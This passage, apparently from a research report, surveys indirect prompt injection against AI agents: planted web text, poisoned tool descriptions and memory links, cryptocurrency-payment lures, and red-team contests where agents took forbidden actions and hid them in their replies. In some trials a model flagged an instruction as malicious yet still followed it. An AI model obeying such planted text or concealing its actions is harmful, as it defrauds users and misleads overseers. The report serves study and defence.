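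OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps, went furthest in leaving these decisions to its owner. Commercial agents were also still spreading. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested the commercial products Atlas, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Meta's Manus in the first half of 2026. It left out Google's Project Mariner because the trial version could not complete the tasks. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), the ordinary browsers Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge were also adding agentic features by October 2026.

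A user who watches one of these agents may still not see everything it reads. *What It Is, Not What It Says* describes two ways the software can send a page to the model. It can send a picture of the page, and the model replies with the coordinates of the place to click. Or it can send text from the browser's internal description of the page, with each element numbered, and the model replies with something like "click [1582]". That description can include text the page never displays.

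Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away. Staufer and colleagues found that agents acting for a user often ignore it. Perplexity defends this by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for someone. If that is right, an agent may read anything its user could, and the user's habits limit what it reads.

### How one outsider can write both the description and the reply

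The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting models to outside services. Anthropic published it in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a separate connection for every combination of model and service. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents in the Index supported it, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) is based on evidence from 177,000 MCP tools.

Suppose a hotel booking site runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, and a user connects an agent to it. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server and copies the reply into the model's context. The reply contains each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the required format for requests. If the model then searches for a room, the server also writes the tool output.

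The booking site has now written two parts of the context. Its tool description appears next to the developer's instructions before the user types anything, and its reply arrives later as a result xₖ. The description can affect the agent even if the tool is never used. If a user has connected two booking sites and one describes its tool as the most reliable source of hotel prices, the model may try that one first. The site can also change the description after the user has approved the connection, because the protocol lets it notify the agent's software that the list of tools has changed.

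Vetting the owner of a server solves only part of this problem. A mail company can run its MCP server honestly and still deliver a swindler's message unchanged, and a server for a code-hosting site will pass on whatever strangers have written in a project's issues. The owner of the firm in the invoice example might reasonably trust the mail company, but has no reason to trust everyone who can send mail through it.

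### Memory, and runs that nobody asked for

In an ordinary session the context starts as (s, u), the system instructions and the user's request. Some newer agents instead start with

c₀ = (s, m, r, e),

where m is the memory left by earlier sessions, r is a standing instruction the user gave when setting up the agent, and e is the event that started this run. The user may have written r months ago and may not know that the agent is running.

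Staufer and colleagues list six agents for businesses, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, that can start when a new email arrives or a database changes and then finish the task with no human involvement. In the hotel example, whoever wrote the newsletter had no influence until the user asked the agent to answer the unread mail. When an agent starts on each new email, the sender decides when it runs and writes the first outside text it reads.

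Other agents start on a timer. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found similar arrangements when it grouped tool calls, which are a model's requests to a tool, by purpose. One group was system checks made during heartbeats, and another was monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages. On a scale of 1 to 10 for how independently the agent was acting, these groups averaged 8.0 and 7.5, among the highest in the study. Their average risk scores were only 1.1 and 1.7, because an unnecessary alert does little damage. But a score for the alert doesn't cover the agent's other permissions, which also affect how much damage an email-reading agent could do.

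Memory carries outside content forward even when nobody is attacking. After session j, the software updates the notes by some rule g:

mⱼ₊₁ = g(mⱼ, cₙ),

where cₙ is everything in the context when the session ended. If g saves a hotel's claim that it is the closest to the station, that claim will be in the starting context of later sessions. Unless the software also saves where the claim came from, the agent will find it among notes about the user's own preferences with nothing to mark it as an advertisement.

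Researchers are also building proactive agents, which decide for themselves when to offer help. Wang and colleagues describe them as making suggestions and proposing next steps without being instructed each time. They tested their seller's text on three such systems. One gives the assistant the user's notes, another decides when to activate the assistant, and a third retrieves memories of earlier interactions. With these agents, even the user's request may be no more specific than a general wish for help. That weakens the rule that outside content may guide a task but not change it, because the user hasn't set a task against which to judge a change.

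### Agents that stay closer to home

Many agents read much less than this. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, lets businesses build agents called Breeze from templates. Staufer and colleagues report that these agents work mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits what they can do outside the company. By default, the person who sets up an agent has to approve its actions, although an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues also found that the 13 business agents among the 30 in the Index tend to have a narrower range of possible actions than the others.

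Companies can also restrict an agent's browsing to a list of approved sites. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) says businesses increasingly do this, but gives no figures. It notes that outsiders can still reach such an agent through wiki pages, comments and third-party widgets on an approved site. Outsiders can also reach agents through many internal databases. For example, customers may have written most of a complaints database, even if the company keeps it on its own computers behind a password.

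A business that lets its agent read only documents written by its own staff still has nearly the control that the optimists described. It gives up that control gradually as it adds customer records, then approved websites and finally the open web. The Index does not count how many deployments stop at each stage. It covers only publicly available products, so it leaves out the private systems that companies build for their own staff.

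### What people have used the access for

Product documents specify what an agent may read, but researchers need usage data to learn what agents actually open. The most detailed published figures come from Comet, whose desktop users Yang and colleagues studied from July 9 to October 22, 2025. They counted a query as agentic if the assistant took control of the browser or acted on another application, such as email, through a connector. They randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used the agent, classified all their agentic queries, and recorded the website where the agent worked.

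The study gives a figure for every site with more than 1 percent of these queries. The sites are grouped below by who writes most of their content, which is a judgement, as the study did not measure it.

| Where the agent worked | Share of agentic queries | Who writes most of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Email, messengers, LinkedIn, YouTube, Instagram, X and Facebook | 36.5% | People other than the user |
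| Amazon, Google Maps and GitHub | 7.5% | Sellers, reviewers and programmers |
| Google Docs and related programs, Canva and Notion | 14.6% | The user and the user's colleagues |
| Coursera, NetAcad and Canvas | 5.2% | Course providers |
| All other sites | About 36% | Unknown |

Email alone accounted for 11 percent and LinkedIn for 9 percent. On this grouping, at least four in ten agentic queries took the agent to a place where other people write most of the text, so reading outside content was part of ordinary use within months of the launch. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents read there. An agent sending a new email may not need to open old ones, and only 49 percent of email queries involved searching or filtering messages. On the other hand, the figure leaves out queries in which the assistant only searched the web and answered, which also put strangers' text in its context.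 Yang and colleagues excluded these because they changed nothing outside the assistant.

If a principal managed an agent's inputs by approving sites one at a time, a short list would cover some jobs but block most of the queries in others. The top five sites accounted for 97 percent of agentic queries about music but only 28 percent of those about managing accounts. Even where a short list worked, it might not greatly reduce the number of people who can write what the agent reads. LinkedIn accounted for 93 percent of the queries about professional networking, and anyone with an account can write a profile there.

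These users were not typical. People with access from the first day were 4 percent of Comet users but made 19 percent of the agentic queries, and the study left out business accounts. Software did the sorting, and its labels matched reference answers 81 to 89 percent of the time. The version of the agent studied worked on a single website per query, but the version Perplexity released to everyone in November can work across several tabs. Later agents may therefore have mixed more sources in one context.

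Perplexity's later agents also work for longer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's search product with Computer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. In sessions that began with nearly identical queries, Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for the search product. That is enough time to open many pages, though the comparison doesn't show how much of it Computer spent reading.

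Perplexity, which sells both products, supplied the data. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* pointed out that the company employs three of the four people who wrote the comparison and employed five of the six who wrote the earlier study. Outsiders can't check the list of websites or the claims about how much time the agent saves, but Perplexity's involvement gives more reason to doubt the claims, since the list doesn't flatter the product in any obvious way.

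### Whether people use the approvals they have

Users who read each approval request carefully could catch many effects of outside content before they cause harm. The best evidence on whether users do this comes from Claude Code, whose default settings until August 2026 required the user to approve each action.

Anthropic's study of autonomy, which used data from late 2025 and early 2026, defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Newer users let Claude Code carry out every action without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between stops) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something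 goes wrong. This is a sensible way to catch programming mistakes, but it is less reliable against text planted by an attacker, who can choose an action that looks like part of the job.

Most of these stretches of work are short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 1 in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Total exposure is still large because people use the product heavily. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put average use at 20 hours per user per week.

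Anthropic can see only individual requests from other companies' agents and cannot link them into sessions. It had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic considers an overestimate. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 percent, seemed to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of these may have been tests, which Anthropic often can't tell from real use.

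Figures that Anthropic released in August make the approvals look weaker still. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips the requests. Most requests concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading. To test this, Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

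The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also had an interest in promoting auto mode, in which a second program checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. That program blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to explain if people read every request with equal care. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automated check is better than constant requests. But he noted that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous actions. He also worried more about instructions hidden in outside content than about an agent's own mistakes.

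Users do pay attention to some approval requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole job, they reject it 39 percent of the time. A plan is easier to judge than a command late in a long session, but it can't reflect what the agent will read after the user accepts it.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and announced on October 22 that most other Claude apps would follow the next week. Users can change the setting, and Anthropic still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. For those who keep the default, though, it is now mainly the developer, acting through software, who limits how much outside content influences each action.

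### How many firms use agents, and what the developers disclose

In its annual survey, the consulting firm McKinsey asked businesses how far they had got with agents, which it defined as systems based on large AI models that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is based on 1,719 responses received between May 4 and June 8. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents came from 97 countries, and 36 percent worked for organisations with revenues above $1 billion. Among those large organisations, 40 percent reported scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year before. Among smaller ones, the share was 22 percent, almost unchanged.

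The numbers are much lower within any one part of a business. Of all respondents, 12 percent reported scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. A large company therefore counts among the 40 percent even if it uses agents widely in only one department. The survey did not cover what the agents read. An agent in knowledge management might search only the company's own reports, or it might collect articles from the web, and both would count the same.

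The usage studies leave a similar gap. None of them measured how much of an agent's context came from outsiders, partly because of how the companies protect users' privacy. Perplexity gave its classifiers a rewritten description of what each user wanted, along with some context such as the website. OpenAI and Anthropic also used automated classification so that researchers would not read people's messages. *How are AI agents used?* found little evidence about which environments agents enter, or whether their developers have restricted those environments.

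Staufer and colleagues looked at agents from the developers' side. They chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. All 30 were publicly available, could use tools several times in a row without step-by-step instructions, and could change things outside the conversation. Each had also attracted wide public interest or come from an important company. For each agent, they looked up 45 items of information in public documents, up to the end of 2025, but did not test the product. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantial comments.

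Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents were empty. The share of empty entries was highest for business agents, at 66 percent, and browser agents, at 60 percent. Only seven agents had documented defences against prompt injection. An empty entry means the researchers found nothing published, so some companies may have defences they haven't described. A customer deciding whether to connect a mailbox has the same published documents to rely on.

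In the Index, ten agents showed users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and another six summarized the reasoning without the details of each tool call. Twelve either offered no way to monitor usage or only warned users who had reached a limit. For many of the business agents, the researchers could not tell whether customers could inspect individual runs. These findings concern what customers can see, and developers may keep fuller logs.

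When several companies contribute to one agent, there may be no single log of everything it read. OpenAI makes both the model behind ChatGPT agent and the software around it, and can see how people use it. A Breeze agent runs an OpenAI model inside HubSpot's software, with instructions and permissions that the customer chose. Staufer and colleagues note that neither HubSpot nor its customer can fully control or see what the other contributes, and that all the companies have limited control over exchanges with external tools. If such an agent acted on a fraudulent message, the customer might need records from both HubSpot and the owner of an outside tool to find out what the agent had read.

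## What has been planted on the web for agents to read

The usage studies record where agents worked, but not how often they came across text written to steer them. Several research teams have looked for such text on the public web.

### Searching billions of pages

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which reports a search for prompt injections on public web pages. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion pages. They looked for phrases common in prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to sort the matches by intent and assess whether each fitted the rest of its page. People then reviewed the results.

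Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that its malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the number of cases, so the rise could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, gave full counts for an earlier snapshot, about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025. It covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). From earlier research and reports of attacks, they compiled 3,963 telltale phrases, including many variants of the same instruction. Searching for each phrase separately would have meant going through 200 terabytes of text thousands of times, so they used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which checks for all the phrases in a single pass.

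This produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers grouped those with the same wording and surroundings, then judged whether the text gave an instruction to a machine or merely quoted one. They accepted 12,075 passages, on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, so more than half of the raw matches were false alarms. The share of pages with such text was

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008,

or about 1 page in 124,000. By coincidence, this is close to the invented figure in the earlier exposure calculation, but it covers text written for any purpose, including jokes.

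Website operators wrote 81 percent of these passages. Another 18 percent came from people who supply sites with content such as job advertisements. Only 220 passages, or 1.8 percent, were in comments or other user contributions. The crawl therefore contained few cases of strangers leaving instructions on someone else's website. Planted text was also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites will encounter less of it.

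Khodayari and colleagues found more examples with Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet. That brought the total to 15,387 passages on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They searched these services for known phrases, so the added examples help describe planted text but can't show how common it is.

Much of the text is copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped passages that differed only in a few words and found that 54 templates covered 95 percent of the total. One template, an instruction for an AI to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, usually on a single page of each. One operator or one piece of software may therefore be responsible for the text on half the hosts in the study.

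### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 passages by purpose, and could put one passage under several headings.

| Purpose | What the text asks an AI to do | Passages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption, including pranks | Produce nonsense, abandon the task or run a harmful command | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting a site's content | Leave the material alone, or not train on it | 4,093 | 1,795 |
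| Detecting bots | Give itself away, for example by using a set phrase | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Ignore its instructions, for no evident reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promotion | Praise, cite or recommend something | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Reveal its instructions or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Because of the overlaps, the table doesn't yield a single malicious share. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which would make most planted text an attack. But many of the same hosts also had text that protected their content. The number with both must be at least

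1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617.

A site owner who objects to AI companies copying a website may ask the companies' software to return random numbers, to try to spoil the data. This is hostile to the companies but mostly a nuisance to someone whose agent happens to read the page. Google also found many harmless pranks, including invisible instructions for an AI to change its tone.

Some requests from site owners are meant to help. Google gives the example of a site that asks AI tools to add relevant context for readers to their summaries. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its 2026 report on planted text with a notice asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational. Other owners set tests, such as job advertisements that ask automated applicants to include a phrase that will expose them, and pages that ask an AI to contact an address that records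 the visit. A few owners want to do damage. Google found a page that sends AI readers to a second page that never stops loading text.

Search manipulation is the most common purpose that works directly against an agent's user. Of the 1,521 promotional passages, 1,040 promoted content or products, 502 demanded a positive review and 48 recommended a job candidate. Google found one elaborate example that an automated marketing program seemed to have written.

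Attempts to steal data were rare and poorly done. Nine of the 13 passages asked for the system instructions and four for other secrets. Google also found a small number of attempts, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. Google did not see significant use of the better methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

The reports of fraud come mainly from security companies. One of them, Forcepoint, searched live websites and published ten examples in the same week as Google. Mayur Sewani's report for the company, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes one page with a payment link and instructions for an agent to send $5,000, and another meant to steer agents towards a donation link. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The scammers hid some of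 the text by shrinking it to nothing and set other parts to appear only after the page loaded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real AI reviewer.

Khodayari and colleagues counted 157 passages on 24 hosts that were written to make an AI run a destructive command, such as deleting files or a database. Google found similar text and thought the example it published was unlikely to succeed. The 157 passages and the 13 attempts at data theft were on at most 151 pages. Even if all those pages came from Common Crawl, they would amount to about 1 page in 8 million.

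Sewani draws a more alarming conclusion from the ten examples, claiming that every case ends with an agent carrying out a real action and that wording shared between sites suggests organised tooling. But the post documents text on pages, not agents obeying it, and doesn't give the number of pages Forcepoint searched. Some of the ten also look less serious than their labels. The page that supposedly steals a secret key contains an order not to reveal a "flag", the hacking-contest term for a puzzle's hidden answer. Another contains a request for a poem about corn. Shared wording can also spread by copying. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

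### Whether the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different, randomly chosen passages on 13 models. They gave each model the page containing each passage in four forms and asked it to summarise the page, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted text in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent, counting even minor effects such as writing the summary in German.

Models obeyed the planted instructions in 3.9 percent of trials when they received only the page's plain text, compared with 1.1 percent when they received the page's code. The code contains signs that a passage is invisible to human readers, such as a font size of zero, and without those signs the passage looks like ordinary writing. But some of the apparent resistance was failure, because models produced an error in 20 percent of the trials with code, largely because the pages were too long for them.

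Small models were the easiest to mislead, following the planted instruction in 8 percent of trials with plain text. The two commercial models of undisclosed size, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed it in 5 of their 800 trials and pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

None of these models had tools, so the trials don't show whether an agent would have gone on to do something harmful. The security company Zscaler tested that for two sites it found in the summer of 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the company had found hidden text intended to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site offered a library of ready-made Python code and told human visitors they had to buy a key to use it. Text positioned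 off the screen gave agents step-by-step instructions for paying the fee. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler showed the site to an agent with a browser and a payment tool in a closed test environment. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

That rate is much higher than in the summarising trials, but a single site can't support a general figure. The agent could decide how to use its tools, and paying for a key would have been reasonable if the library were genuine. A human programmer could fall for the same offer. The site asked for 0.0012 ether, a few dollars. Zscaler suspects that the site's author kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. The author's account had received some payments, but none matched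 the price, so there is no sign that any real agent had paid.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

The scans looked for text that an agent finds on a page. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting instructions in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" instead. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in. The request is to summarize the page, and then to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations.

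The company's text arrives as u, the user's request, rather than as a tool output xₖ. A model that perfectly distinguished the user's words from outside content would still be fooled, because the software presents the company's words as the user's. The user clicked the button, but only to get a summary.

Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One of the businesses sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that supply the button ready-made and promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

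Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants saved the instruction. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a biased recommendation is hypothetical. Still, the companies behind these attempts were ordinary businesses with something to sell, and they needed no technical skill. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, so users can check for this kind of influence.

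### Tools for criminals

Evidence about criminals' intentions comes from the places where they trade. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. Bitsight, another security company, followed 16 underground forums from February to August. Its main result was a 67 percent rise in mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Overall discussion of AI grew by 45 percent, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent.

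The 67 percent figure combines three subjects, so it doesn't show how much of the new talk was about planting text. Criminals also discuss agents because they want to use them. The main product in Bitsight's findings is an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accounts. It attacks a list of targets and does not plant anything for other people's agents to read. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI subject.

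Criminals have done more with fake software for agents. Forum members were studying a campaign that had set up about 7,600 fraudulent projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills (packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability), and their makers wanted them listed in public directories of agent software. Palmer reported in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026) that researchers at the security company ESET had also seen a big rise in malicious toolsets. A scan for telltale phrases on web pages would probably miss most of these, because the harm comes from installing the software.

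### What the counts leave out, and what they inflate

Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google plans to study social media separately. Email isn't on the public web. These omissions are large, since email and LinkedIn were among the places Comet's users sent the agent most often. A website can also detect an AI agent and show hostile text only to it, while the crawler receives a clean page.

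Both scans depended on known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues warn that theirs may miss text in other languages, disguised text and new wordings, and that it could not read text inside images, so they present their count as a minimum for explicit instructions. A false claim about a product contains no instruction, so neither scan would find it.

The counts also include text that few agents will receive. Just over half of the 15,387 passages were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. An agent that works from a picture of the page or from its visible text never sees these headers. Khodayari and colleagues also accepted every match in a header as genuine without further review. By January 2026, about a third of the passages in page bodies were gone because someone had edited the page or removed a listing.

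### Rare and crude, or early

One reading of these findings is that planted text is a minor problem. Harmful instructions appear on perhaps one page in several million, most are crude orders to ignore everything else, and leading models seldom obey them. Attackers have been able to copy published methods since at least 2023, but in early 2026 Google found little sign that they were using the advanced ones.

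The counts may instead be low because agents worth attacking are new. The age of the planted text offers some support for this. Khodayari and colleagues took their pages from an October 2025 snapshot, when OpenAI had only just launched Atlas, and looked up older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the pages the archive had saved a year earlier, 66 percent already had planted text by October 2024, the month Anthropic released computer use. Most of the people who planted it were probably writing for scrapers and chatbots, which could not spend a visitor's money. Google expects attacks to grow because agents can now carry out harmful actions more reliably and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs.

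The 32 percent rise is weak evidence for either reading. It covers only three months, and Google does not say whether it came from many sites or a few. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one host supplied 548 pages with the same planted instruction, so one owner's decision could greatly change a page count. Counting hosts over several years would be more informative, particularly if the count separated text about payments and email from pranks and requests to scrapers.

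The first interpretation has better support for an agent that reads pages at random, at least up to early 2026. It applies much less to agents that someone has targeted. Whoever made the fake Python library filled its page with terms that programmers search for when their code fails, so that it would rank highly for the people and agents most likely to want it. Zscaler linked the same author to ten GitHub projects connected with similar sites. A scan of the whole web would count these sites as a handful of pages, even if search results sent many agents to them.

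## Experiments in which an attacker writes part of the input

Researchers use simulations to measure how often planted text redirects an agent that has tools and a task, because scans of the web can only count such text. In these simulations, an attacker can write part of the agent's input, and the agent handles no real money or mail.

### How the tests work

The tester builds a small imitation of an office, a shop or a programming project, with tools that return prepared data. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as finding the urgent messages in a mailbox. An attacker can write in one place the agent will read, such as the body of a marketing email. The tester names a forbidden action, such as forwarding a contract to a stranger, and checks the log afterwards to see whether the agent took it.

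In the notation used earlier, the attack replaces one result xₖ with an altered version xₖ′, which stays in the context for every later step. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, score each finished run τ with two yes-or-no checks. Let U(τ) be 1 if the agent completed the user's task, and A(τ) be 1 if it carried out the attacker's. Over N attacked runs,

attack success rate = (1/N) Σ A(τᵢ) and utility under attack = (1/N) Σ U(τᵢ).

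They also measure utility on runs with no attack. An attack success rate means little without these other scores, because an agent that refuses every task would have a rate of zero. An agent can also pass one check and fail the other. For example, it may forward the contract but still answer the user's question correctly, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated user tasks in four settings, was published in 2024 and helped to establish this design. Earlier tests had looked at a single answer or a single tool call. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDojo as among the tests that moved to several steps in a changing environment, with separate checks for usefulness and attacks. Researchers still try new defences on AgentDojo.

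### A public competition

Researchers wrote the attacks in most early tests, so the results depended on their ingenuity. In March 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a three-week contest that anyone could enter, with $40,000 in prizes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The agent used tools such as shopping or home-automation services in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface from screenshots in 8.

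The forbidden action always resembled the agent's job. In one scenario, a user asks the agent whether any email is urgent. The attacker controls one marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the action and make the agent's final reply hide it, because most users see only that reply and the full log of tool calls is too long for them to check. Software inspected the tool calls, and a language model scored the reply. The concealment rule matters for recording inputs because a principal with a complete log may still have no reason to open it.

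Entrants had more help than most real attackers would have. They saw the conversation up to the point where their text appeared and knew the exact action they had to cause. They could also watch the agent's response and try again before submitting an attempt for judging. Gray Swan hid the models' names. It also asked vendors to turn off the separate filters that some run by default, so the results describe the models alone. Most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering.

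The 464 entrants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for each model, so the attackers did not run out of ideas even against the more resistant ones.

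These rates exclude attacks that the agent revealed in its reply. Such attacks still do harm, since an owner whose agent pays a fraudster loses the money even if the agent reports the payment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply did not reveal the attack in about 53 percent of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5 percent. For Opus 4.5, the share of unrevealed attacks was about 24 percent, which implies that it took the forbidden action in roughly 2 percent of attempts, four times its published rate.

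Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers see less of the conversation than the entrants did. This accounts for the entrants' extra information but not for differences in skill. The total includes every beginner's failed attempts, and a small number of skilled people influenced the results disproportionately, so one expert's rate could be well above the average.

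Attacks succeeded most often in tool use, at 4.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent in computer use and 2.5 percent in coding. The coding scenarios came from transcripts of real coding agents, whereas a language model simulated some of the tools in the other settings. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models resisted better in coding because those scenarios looked more like their safety training. If so, models may be less resistant in settings that are less familiar to them.

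### Whether an attack on one model works on another

After the contest, Gray Swan selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and reran them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5 percent of the time on Opus 4.5.

How well an attack worked on other models depended strongly on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Pope had observed in 2023 that the most effective attacks on ChatGPT began on much weaker models. On this evidence, practising on a weak model no longer helps much against the strongest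 ones, but an attacker who beats the strongest model can probably use the same text on almost any other model.

This may be exaggerated, because entrants could adapt an attack that succeeded on one model for use on others, and because 44 attacks is a small sample. But some techniques were clearly general. One entrant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

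Anthropic proposed the contest, and one of its models did best. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order, so entrants could not easily have favoured one company. But Anthropic also commented on the design, so the contest would be worth repeating with scenarios from people outside the laboratories. Gray Swan says it will try to hold further rounds every quarter.

### What a small rate becomes over many attempts

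A low rate per attempt protects an agent only from attackers who give up. As in the earlier calculation for web pages, k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p give at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a rate of 1 percent and 100 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634,

or about 63 percent. At 0.2 percent per attempt the figure is 18 percent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* accordingly described a rate of 1 percent as a "meaningful risk". The hundred attempts need not all go to one victim. A fraudster who emails a hundred people's agents once each has the same chance of at least one success, if the agents fail independently.

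A Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 shows that real attempts are not independent. The measured rates come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

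The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If p differs between scenarios, the average chance of success is 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ], where E is the average over scenarios. This is never higher than the result of using the average p in the simple formula. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average rate per attempt is still 1 percent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43 percent of scenarios.

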